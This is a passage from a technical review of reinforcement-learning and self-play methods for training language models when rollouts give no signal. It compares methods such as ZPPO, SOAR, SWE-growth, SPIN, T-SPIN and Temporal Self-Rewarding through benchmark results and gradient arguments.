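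Selection also runs short of useful problems as the policy improves. In the VinePPO runs on GSM8K, accuracy on the training problems approached 95%, and LILO could no longer reliably fill its batches with high-variance problems. Foster and colleagues had to double the number of candidates, from four to eight times the batch size. Test accuracy was still below 60%, so most of the training problems had stopped providing a useful signal long before the policy had mastered that kind of problem.

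Concentrating on the few useful problems that remain can make this worse. When the team kept a store of high-variance problems and refreshed it only occasionally, the policy overfitted badly. They also used LILO to try to improve Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, on the same dataset. LILO still found plenty of high-variance problems, but accuracy barely rose. The model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old problems as it learned new ones. Better selection cannot add problems to an exhausted pool, so the remaining options are to help the policy with tasks it always fails or to generate new tasks.

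## Getting a signal from tasks the policy always fails

Tasks that a policy always fails can take up much of a training run. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with a group of 16 rollouts for each problem. Every rollout failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. Dropping these problems saves computation, but the policy then never learns to solve them.

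### Four algorithms at a success rate of zero

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests whether a better algorithm can get a policy to start learning a task it never solves. The task is a search puzzle on a graph with a central node and ten branches, each ten nodes long. The prompt lists the connections between nodes, and the policy must give the path from the centre to a particular node at the end of a branch. Only the exact path earns a reward.

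The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never sampled a correct path. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with four algorithms:

- Dr. GRPO uses only the reward for the final answer.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success.
- Rewarding Progress also scores each step, but estimates the chance of success with another model, called a prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims for at least one success in N attempts, which encourages varied answers.

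All four ended with a success rate of zero, although VinePPO and Rewarding Progress trained for about five times as long as the others. On a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four learned the task.

Scoring each step does not help if the chance of success is zero both before and after the step, because the score is then zero. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that already solved the large puzzle 65% and 85% of the time. About half of the step scores were then nonzero, but the policy still failed and often filled its output with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the policy for the step scores to guide it. When failure is almost certain, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning puts very large weights on the failed rollouts, which probably made training unstable.

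A policy trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large puzzle when half of the training graphs were easier ones with five branches of five nodes. Other easy graphs did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the policy learned to explore only two branches. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never practised backtracking. In both cases it solved the easy half and none of the hard half. An equal mixture of all four sizes also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easy tasks will transfer.

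This fits the theory of Huang, Wen and colleagues that practice on shorter tasks raises the success rate on longer ones. The prover with 65% accuracy had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, so much of the skill transferred to large graphs without any practice on them. But the study used one small model and one artificial puzzle, and many real tasks have no obvious easier version.

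### Changing the loss on failed rollouts

Without easier tasks, a trainer can still change how the loss treats a group of rollouts that all failed. According to *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), RL-ZVP creates nonzero advantages from the policy's entropy at each token, which measures how uncertain the policy was about what to write next. Tokens with high entropy get higher advantages.

The reasoning is that uncertain tokens often mark the important decisions in a solution. When Yu and colleagues replaced the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in correct solutions, accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much as when they replaced the 5% with the lowest entropy. But entropy doesn't show whether a decision was right. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on groups with zero advantage and found that a method that estimates how likely each token is to be correct scored 3.2 points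 higher on average than RL-ZVP.

LENS, a method by Feng and colleagues, penalizes confident mistakes. It treats the policy as a predictor of which answers are correct. An ideal policy that spreads its probability evenly over a problem's correct answers gives each one probability D, which is 1 for a single correct answer and 0.5 for two. If the policy being trained gives an answer probability π, the predicted chance that the answer is correct is π/D.

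Maximum-likelihood training of this predictor raises log(π/D) for correct answers and log(1 − π/D) for wrong ones. The gradients are s(y) and −π/(D − π) × s(y), where s(y) is again the direction that makes the answer more likely. This is the same as a policy gradient with these rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer
- −π/(D − π) for a wrong answer

Suppose D is 1 and a group contains two wrong answers, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Their rewards are −1 and −0.11. Subtracting the mean gives −0.44 and +0.44, so the update makes the rarer mistake more likely. LENS therefore moves probability away from the policy's most likely mistakes, but doesn't indicate which answer is correct. This helps only if a correct answer is among the alternatives that gain probability. In tests with two models on the MATH benchmark, LENS did better than GRPO, mainly on the harder problems.

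### Training on a teacher's solutions

A stronger model, or teacher, can supply the correct answers that the policy never samples. ReLIFT, from *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. During GRPO training, it stores the hardest questions with worked solutions, and when it has a full batch, it fine-tunes the policy on them for one step. The developer therefore needs solutions only for the hardest questions.

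A teacher can also grade the policy's own rollouts. In on-policy distillation, the advantage of each token is:

log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

A token that is twice as likely under the teacher as under the policy gets an advantage of about +0.69, and one half as likely gets about −0.69. The rollouts can therefore give a signal even when they all fail. In *Distill Where You Fail*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) started with 57,000 maths problems and selected about 2,000 that the policy failed in all eight attempts and the teacher solved in all eight. Distilling on this subset gave better results than using the full set.

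On failed rollouts, the teacher gives the policy's tokens low probabilities, so most advantages are negative and the policy learns mainly what not to write. Han and colleagues therefore combined distillation with supervised training on the teacher's correct solutions. Their method, RSTG, uses both only when every rollout in a group fails, and gives distillation more weight on problems that the teacher solves reliably.

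With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, RSTG reached an average maths score of 55.4, compared with 52.5 for ReLIFT, 51.6 for GRPO and 49.5 for RL-ZVP. RL-ZVP scored below GRPO on maths for all three pairs of models in the study, but above it on code for two of them.

### Showing a teacher's solution in the prompt

Imitating a much larger model can damage a small policy's other abilities. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, avoid this by putting the teacher's solution in the prompt and training only on what the policy writes. Their method, ZPPO, works as follows:

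1. The policy attempts a question several times. If fewer than half of its answers are correct, the question counts as hard.
2. One new prompt shows a correct teacher solution and a wrong one from the policy, in random order. It states that one is correct but not which.
3. Another new prompt shows the policy's wrong answers and reasoning, and states that they are all wrong.
4. The policy answers the new prompts, and the update uses these rollouts together with those on the original question.
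5. The question stays in a replay buffer until the policy answers at least half of its attempts correctly without help, or until newer questions displace it.

Hiding which solution is correct was important. With a two-billion-parameter policy, the success rate on the paired prompts rose from 23% to 56%. When the prompt showed only the correct solution, the success rate started at 88%, but a judge model classed 87% of the rollouts as copies. After training, that policy scored lower on tests than one trained without teacher solutions.

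ZPPO also helped with questions that the policy had always failed when they entered the buffer. Of those the policy attempted again, 28% reached a success rate of at least 50% without help, compared with 4% under GRPO with the same buffer.

Lee and colleagues compared several remedies on a 0.8-billion-parameter policy. All versions trained on questions about images and used the replay buffer. The scores are averages over 10 text, 16 image and 5 video benchmarks.

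| Method | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| RL-ZVP | 29.0 | 45.8 | 50.7 |
| LENS | 29.3 | 46.1 | 50.9 |
| ReLIFT | 28.1 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| GRPO plus prompts with wrong answers | 29.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 |
| GRPO plus prompts with paired solutions | 31.5 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| ZPPO, with both kinds of prompt | 33.1 | 50.3 | 52.9 |

RL-ZVP and LENS, which use no teacher solutions, scored at most 0.6 points higher than GRPO. Doubling the number of rollouts added at most 0.5 points. ReLIFT did better on images, which its training questions were about, but worse on text and video. Lee and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own. However, Han and colleagues' maths results also suggest that RL-ZVP adds little.

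ZPPO has no correct solution to show the policy when the teacher also fails. This happened more often with larger policies, up to nine billion parameters, because the 27-billion-parameter teacher also failed more of the questions that were still hard for them. As a result, the paired prompts helped larger policies less on image benchmarks.

### Learning from reviews of failed attempts

A failed attempt can contain a lot of correct work. Yu and colleagues had a language model check the steps in a policy's failed maths solutions, and it labelled 51.5% of the steps correct.

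*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own reviews of its attempts. The model tries to fix a software bug and then writes a review that identifies an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and any correction. Supervised training raises the probability of the words in the review but not of the actions in the attempt. The model does not see old reviews when it tries again, so any improvement must come from changes to its parameters.

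To test this at a success rate near zero, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one task 1.75% of the time and another 3.29% of the time. But 64 failures don't prove that the initial success rate was zero. A model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about 32% of the time, and one at 3.29% would do so about 12% of the time. At 3.29%, about 23% of groups of eight would contain a success, so GRPO would get a training signal from those groups.

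The evidence is stronger for tasks that the model sometimes solves. After 20 updates on 767 such tasks, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The reviews worked equally well when the model was not told whether its attempt had passed the final tests, perhaps because it still had the results of tests it had run itself.

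Progress on the training tasks levelled off after about 20 updates. Light and colleagues suspect that the reviews became repetitive as the model returned to familiar tasks, so this signal may also fade when outputs become similar.

### A teacher that writes practice problems

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan et al., 2026) tests whether a model can write its own easier problems. The method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher that writes practice problems and a student that tries to solve them. The aim is to improve the student on competition problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts. Half of these problems are for training and half for testing, and the teacher never sees any of them.

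SOAR has an outer loop that trains the teacher and an inner loop that trains the student. Each round of the outer loop works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, in four sets of 64.
2. Each set trains four separate copies of the current student for about ten steps of reinforcement learning.
3. These copies attempt 64 of the hard training problems. The set's reward is their average gain in accuracy over the current student.
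4. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new current student. Otherwise the student stays as it was.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher to favour the kinds of questions that earned higher rewards.

Replacing the current student with a better one makes further gains harder. In one run, the teacher's reward fell after each replacement and recovered as the teacher found more suitable questions. No run had more than four replacements in 200 rounds.

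Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh students on the hard problems together with the question sets that had led to replacements. The table gives the percentage of hard test problems from the MATH and HARP collections that each student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training data | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems and SOAR questions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
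| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Hard problems and 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

The questions also transferred to OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not used. Questions developed for HARP raised the score on OlympiadBench's hard problems from 6.9% to 12.0%. But the student remained weak in absolute terms. It solved 1.7% of the hard MATH problems on a single attempt, compared with 0.5% after training on hard problems only.

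The untrained model scored 7.5% on MATH, which shows that it could solve many of these problems, though rarely. Larger groups might therefore find more of the rare successes. Increasing the group size from 32 to 128 raised the hard-only result on MATH from 9.6% to 12.4%. But a SOAR run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, which by the reported run times is at least four times the computation of this larger baseline. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how direct training would perform with the same computation as SOAR.

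### Measured progress and well-posed questions

Many self-play systems reward the teacher for the difficulty of its questions, which takes less compute to measure than the student's progress on real problems. Sundaram and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, in which the teacher earns nothing for a question the student never solves and otherwise earns 1 minus the student's success rate. Students trained on 128 questions from teachers with this reward reached 14.1% on the hard MATH problems, compared with 19.1% for students given the same number of questions from teachers trained with SOAR's reward.

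Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7.5 and 3.7 points. One of the three teachers trained on difficulty produced questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. The questions from teachers trained on difficulty also became much less varied, covering the equivalent of about 11 distinct concepts, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for SOAR's teachers. The untrained model's questions sometimes helped students as much as SOAR's did, so SOAR mainly made teachers produce useful questions more reliably. Its teachers got no better at solving the hard problems themselves.

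A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether each question was well posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether the teacher's answer was correct:

| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Teacher trained on difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| Teacher trained by SOAR | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR questions that led to replacements | 64.6% | 32.8% |

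Sundaram and colleagues conclude that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers. Their results do show that a student can improve even when most of the answer key is wrong. One possible reason is that the reward gave partial credit for answers in the required format.

The comparison between teachers is less conclusive. Teachers trained on difficulty produced questions that were well posed about as often as the SOAR questions that led to replacements, so their worse results more likely come from a lack of variety in the questions than from poorly posed ones. Correcting the answers while leaving the questions unchanged would distinguish between these explanations.

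### Failed repairs in software repositories

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated programming tasks leave a policy without a training signal. One model, the injector, planted bugs in software repositories, and the policy tried four times to repair each bug. Of the 63 groups of four attempts, 47 contained only failures and 3 only successes, so 79% gave no signal.

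A stronger teacher repaired 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts. After 12 steps of supervised training on the teacher's repairs, three of five retested tasks had both successes and failures. This is weak evidence that the training helped. A policy with a constant 10% success rate would fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, so some of the tasks might have had mixed results when retested without any training.

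The full method uses the teacher to produce the first successes and then switches to reinforcement learning. The supervised stage uses tasks that the policy fails in all four attempts and the teacher solves at least twice. The policy then tries again, and GRPO trains it on tasks that it solves in only some attempts and where the teacher still does better. The injector earns a reward when its bug qualifies for either stage.

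Training ran for three rounds, the first of which also used solutions from a teacher model, Kimi K3. Over these rounds, the policy's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repository tasks, rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. Its score on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests command-line work and was not part of the training, rose from 11.0% to 17.2%. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro and 13.1% on TerminalBench 2.1. Self-play with the teacher's solutions but without this selection of tasks reached 29.9% and 14.7%.

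Both stages contributed. In the second round, the full method reached 16.0% on TerminalBench, compared with 11.3% for supervised training alone and 12.0% for GRPO alone. Scores also fell to 11.3% when the GRPO tasks were chosen before the supervised stage and not updated afterwards.

The policy could learn even from a teacher that was slightly weaker overall. In a separate test on 688 tasks, the policy initially solved 195 and the teacher solved 192. After training on the teacher's successes, the policy solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. Part of this gain may be luck, since scores for the same model vary by about a percentage point between evaluations.

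### What each remedy needs

These methods replace the missing successes with different resources:

| Remedy | Source of the new signal | What the policy must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding easier tasks | Easier tasks with a verifier | Solve some of them and transfer the skill |
| RL-ZVP and LENS | The policy's own probabilities | Reach a correct answer after shifting away from common mistakes |
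| ReLIFT, RSTG and ZPPO | A model that solves the failed tasks | Learn from its solutions |
| Self-retrospection | Feedback from the attempt | Work out what went wrong |
| SOAR | Known answers to the hard problems | Write useful practice problems |
| SWE-growth | Software tests and a model that solves some failed tasks | Learn from its repairs |

A developer with the strongest available model can't rely on a better teacher, although the weak-teacher result suggests that models with different strengths can help each other. SOAR needs no stronger model, but it can reward progress only on problems with known answers. Self-retrospection can work without a final verdict, but the model may train on mistaken explanations of its failures.

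Where suitable easier problems already exist, using them takes much less compute than training a model to write them. In the SOAR experiments, training on 128 ordinary MATH problems worked slightly better than training on the generated questions for MATH, and about as well for HARP. But adding 128 HARP problems raised the score on HARP's hard problems only from 8.2% to 8.7%, while SOAR's questions raised it to 12.3%.

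## Earlier versions of the policy as opponents and as rejected answers

Even a developer with no stronger teacher has weaker models, because training leaves behind earlier checkpoints of the policy. An improved policy differs from those checkpoints even when its current outputs all look alike. Game-playing systems have long used old checkpoints as opponents, and some methods for language models now use the checkpoints' answers as the rejected answers in preference pairs.

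### Past opponents in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a system for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how it learned over ten months by playing against itself, using PPO. The latest version played itself in 80% of the games and a past version in the other 20%.

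The system picked past version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to exp(qᵢ), where qᵢ was a quality score. Every ten iterations, it added the current version to the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. When a past version won a game, its score stayed the same. When it lost, the score changed as follows:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01/(N × pᵢ)

N is the number of past versions. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the system picking some versions less often than others, so on average each score falls in proportion to how often the current policy beats that version. Suppose the pool holds 100 versions that start with equal scores, and the policy always beats one of them but beats another only half the time. After 20,000 games against the pool, the system would pick the first 37% as often as the second. Berner and colleagues observed that old versions soon dropped out of use while the policy was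 improving quickly, but that the policy faced a wide range of past versions when progress slowed.

Playing against past versions would be a poor way to enlarge the gradient in such a game. A policy that plays an equally good copy of itself wins half the time, so the variance of the reward for winning stays at its maximum of 0.25 however strong the policy becomes. Against an old version that it beats 95% of the time, the variance is only 0.048. OpenAI Five also earned rewards for events such as collecting resources, but its reward for winning varied most against the current version.

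Berner and colleagues used past opponents to prevent what they call strategy collapse. A policy that has to beat only its latest version needs only a narrow set of strategies and can forget how to play against others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the policy could move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time without getting any better. A pool containing all three would expose the weakness of each. The 80/20 split worked, but it may not be the best choice, since the team set many details of the system without full ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time).

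Training on old data was more clearly harmful. In smaller training runs, the team delayed sending game records to the optimizer, so the policy learned from moves chosen by slightly older parameters. Training slowed severely once the delay exceeded a few versions. An old version can therefore be a useful opponent even when its moves would be poor training data.

### A card game where current opponents worked better

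*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) directly compares current and past versions of the policy as opponents. Big 2 is a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Each PPO run lasted 320,000 games. The trained policy played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three simple programs. A player only as good as the programs would win 25% of the time.

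| Opponents during training | Wins against random play | Against a greedy program | Against a stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool of checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Only the stronger program | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Patwa suggests that old checkpoints dilute the training signal, because the policy plays some of its games against opponents whose mistakes it can already exploit. This agrees with the variance argument, but the evidence is weak. Each result comes from a single training run, and with 1,000 games per test, chance alone could produce differences of one to three points. The gap was larger, at 3.7 to 6.1 points, for another algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each move.

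The checkpoint runs also learned from less data over the same number of games. When the current policy plays all four seats, all four provide training examples, but seats played by checkpoints provide none. The tests used fixed programs, so they could not show whether either policy was vulnerable to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses, which is the problem OpenAI Five used past opponents to address.

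### Why SPIN runs out of signal

Language models don't usually win or lose games against each other, so self-play needs another source of contrast. SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, takes it from a set of human-written answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a policy that has already had supervised training on these answers. In each round the policy answers the same prompts again. Training then treats the human answer, y, as chosen and the policy's answer, y′, as rejected. With π_t as the policy at the start of the round, the loss is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference:

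loss = −log σ(λ × [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))])

At the start of a round every pair has the same weight, so the expected update is proportional to:

average s(y) over human answers − average s(y′) over the policy's answers

The second average is zero for any policy, so the round's first expected update points in the same direction as supervised training on the human answers. If the policy already gives every answer the same probability as the human data do, the first average is also zero, and so is the expected update.

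Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that a policy matching the human data is a global minimum of the loss for every value of λ, while any other policy fails to be a minimum for some λ. The method should therefore stop when the policy matches the human data, so those data set a ceiling on what the policy can learn.

Later work attributes SPIN's instability to this ceiling. If y and y′ are the same text, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2 for every policy, so any policy is optimal. But a constant loss also has zero gradient, which would leave the policy unchanged.

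Damage is more likely when the two distributions match but the texts in each pair differ. Averaged over all possible pairs, any change to the policy would then raise the loss. But a training run has a limited set of pairs, and the policy can lower the loss on those by learning accidental differences between the texts. Over repeated rounds, this could make the policy worse.

The experiments used Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat dataset. The supposedly human answers in UltraChat came from OpenAI's models. SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and further gains approached zero.

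### T-SPIN and the comparison with the initial model

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, add a third answer to each pair. Before self-play begins, the initial model answers every prompt once, and these answers, y₀, stay fixed. The loss of their method, T-SPIN, is:

loss = −log σ(α × [log π(y) − log π(y′)]) − β × log σ(α × [log π(y′) − log π(y₀)])

The historical term, which is multiplied by β, raises the probability of the current policy's answers relative to the initial model's. Its gradient does not disappear when y and y′ become identical. The defaults are α = 1 and β = 0.1.

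T-SPIN also drops the reference policy. SPIN rewards an increase in an answer's probability since the start of the round, so a human answer can earn a higher reward than the policy's answer and still be less probable. This happened in nearly half of the training samples that Wang, Sun and colleagues examined.

Zephyr-7B averaged 38.56 on ten benchmarks before it was trained for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat prompts. T-SPIN leaves out the historical term in the first round, when the current and initial models are the same.

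| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without the historical term | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

SPIN's score peaked at 41.14 and then fell by half a point, which could be chance. T-SPIN without the historical term did not decline at the end, so removing the reference policy may have been enough to prevent the drop. In the last round, T-SPIN scored 2.85 points higher than SPIN, and the historical term accounted for 1.68 of those points. Nearly half of that 1.68 came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

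The historical term's benefit was largest in the second round, at 3.11 points, and between 1.16 and 1.68 points after that. This timing also fits poorly with the explanation that the term mainly replaced a faded signal, since the benefit should then have started small and grown as the policy's answers approached the human ones. The term may have helped in some other way, such as by making the early updates steadier.

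Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, stabilize SPIN without any old answers. Writing r for the log of an answer's probability ratio, log(π/π_t), their loss with equal numbers of human and model answers is:

loss = −log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′))

If y and y′ are identical, this loss is lowest at r = 0, so it penalizes any change in that answer's probability. SPACE therefore stops the policy from drifting once the signal is gone, but doesn't restore the signal. On Mistral-7B, SPIN's average over ten benchmarks peaked at 49.33 in the third round and fell to 48.57 by the fifth. SPACE improved in every round and reached 52.43. It was already 1.67 points ahead after the first round, so preventing late drift explains only part of its lead.

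### Temporal Self-Rewarding step by step

In SPIN, the human answers stay fixed while the rejected answers improve. In self-rewarding training, where the policy writes and grades both answers, the rejected answers can catch up with the chosen ones because the policy's worst outputs improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike.

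To connect this to the gradient, they prove a bound on the difference between the score functions of the chosen answer w and the rejected answer l, which sets the direction of the DPO update:

‖s(w) − s(l)‖ ≤ C × ‖h(w) − h(l)‖

Here h(w) and h(l) are the internal representations, and C is a finite number that depends on the pair. The proof uses the mean value theorem, which bounds the change in a smooth function between two points by its steepest slope along the way times the distance between them. It treats text, which is discrete, as if it varied smoothly with its representation. The bound is also only an upper limit, and a large distance allows a large update without making it useful.

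Their remedy takes rejected answers from the past and chosen answers from a slightly more advanced model. After initial fine-tuning for both answering and grading, each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The initial model's worst answer becomes the rejected one, unless the current model wrote one with an equal or lower grade. This step is called anchored rejection.
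3. DPO trains the current model on these pairs to produce a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model grades them. If the best one beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current model again, this time on the upgraded pairs, and the result starts the next round. The temporary model is no longer needed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that old rejected answers keep the margin large and therefore the gradient strong. But in DPO a larger margin lowers a pair's weight, and every run starts with margins of zero. Any benefit to the gradient must then come from the greater difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

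Each round of the new method runs DPO twice, so the team compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. The length-controlled rate adjusts for such judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| Model | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, temporal | Length-controlled, ordinary | Length-controlled, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
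| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.42% | 8.20% | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.69% | 29.44% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.91% | 33.66% | 35.57% | 38.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.14% | 35.90% | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.58% | 35.16% | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The 70B model's raw gain of 0.75 points is too small to be meaningful, since *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points for length-controlled win rates on the same benchmark. The model's length-controlled gain of 3.13 points is more substantial. Among the four larger models, Qwen gained the most and had improved least under ordinary self-rewarding after the first round, as one would expect if the method makes up for a fading signal.

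But the ninefold shrinkage did not stop ordinary self-rewarding from improving the model. The 8B model's win rate rose in every round, from 10.99% to 15.71%, then 17.08%, then 19.69%. DPO can still improve a model using pairs with a small quality gap, as long as the labels are right often enough.

Most of the 8B model's raw gain came from the old rejected answers. A variant without the future model reached 29.06% after four rounds, compared with 29.44% for the full method. The future model mattered more on the length-controlled measure, where it raised the rate from 25.73% to 27.94%.

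The old answers also doubled the number of candidates for rejection, but this seems to explain little of the gain. In the first round the initial and current models are identical, so the variant's only advantage was having more answers to choose from. It won 11.61% of comparisons in that round, against 10.99% for ordinary self-rewarding. Its lead grew to about ten percentage points in the third round.

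Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not work if ordinary self-rewarding did not improve the policy at all. The abstract of the later conference version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the method also helps in online reinforcement learning on maths problems.

### Better answers or merely different ones

A comparison with an old model teaches the policy every consistent difference between its old and new answers, including differences unrelated to quality. Suppose one round of training makes answers slightly better and 20% longer. Two answers from the new policy have similar lengths on average, so the chosen one tends to be longer only if the judge favours length. When the rejected answer comes from the old policy, the chosen one is usually longer whether or not the judge favours length, so DPO trains the policy to write even longer answers.

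On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary self-rewarding made the 8B model's answers 42% longer than the initial model's, and the temporal method made them 56% longer. Length can't explain the whole gain, since the length-controlled win rate also rose by eight points. For the 3B model, however, the raw win rate more than doubled while the length-controlled rate hardly changed.

The clearest warning is that the temporal method's advantage in length-controlled win rate almost vanished when a separate model, AutoJ-13B, graded the training answers. Between the first and second rounds, the method's length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%, although its raw win rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40%. Ordinary self-rewarding ended with a length-controlled rate of 19.59%.

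The 8B model's gains were small on tests with fixed answers, where scores don't depend on the judge's preferences. Compared with the last round of ordinary self-rewarding, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.3% on GSM8K and from 23.8% to 26.2% on HumanEval. The HumanEval gain is about four of the test's 164 programming problems.

T-SPIN has less protection against this kind of error. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, the current model must at least grade the chosen answer above the rejected one, whereas T-SPIN assumes without checking that the current policy's answers are better than the initial model's. If the policy has become worse at some kind of task, the historical term reinforces the decline. Unlike SPIN's loss, which has a minimum where the policy matches the human answers, the historical term keeps falling as the initial answers become less probable, although its gradient fades as the gap widens.

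*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) finds that rejected answers dominate the DPO loss, which can prevent training from making the chosen answers more probable. If the rejected answers come from an old checkpoint, much of the training may go into moving the policy away from that checkpoint.

### Old rejected answers against fresh ones

An answer from an old checkpoint may also be too easy to reject. If the policy no longer writes anything like it, making it less probable barely changes what the policy produces. The useful part of the update then comes mostly from the chosen answer, much as in supervised training. Sampling the rejected answer from the current policy helps because it shows a mistake the policy still makes.

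Whether an old answer counts as off-policy depends on the definition. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from the current model or a recent checkpoint as on-policy, which would exclude the initial model's answers after several rounds. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts any answer to which the reference policy gives a non-trivial probability, which would still include many of the initial model's answers. The paper argues that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference policy would almost never give the chosen answer. However, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if its chosen answer is very rare.

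SPIN and SPACE both improved more when the policy wrote new rejected answers for another round than when it trained for extra epochs on the old ones. The human answers were the same either way, so the extra improvement came from the new rejected answers or from the new reference policy introduced with them.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of the answers more systematically. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and changed how often they copied the latest parameters to the model that generated the answers. A verifier sorted the maths answers into right and wrong, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to general instructions.

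| When the answer-writing model was updated | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Never (all answers from the starting model) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 training steps | 58.9% | not tested |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Before training, the model scored 47.4% and 27.3%. Answers from the starting model therefore gave a useful signal, but regularly refreshed answers gave a much better signal, especially on general instructions. On maths, answers from a model updated every 100 steps worked as well as answers from one updated every step.

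This doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers, because the chosen ones also came from the more recent model. Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the chosen answers current and takes only the rejected ones from earlier versions of the model, which may be why it avoids the loss seen with entirely old pairs. A decisive test would use the same chosen answers in two runs, with equally low-scoring rejected answers that are old in one run and fresh in the other. T-SPIN's ablation comes closest, but it adds old answers to fresh ones instead of replacing them.

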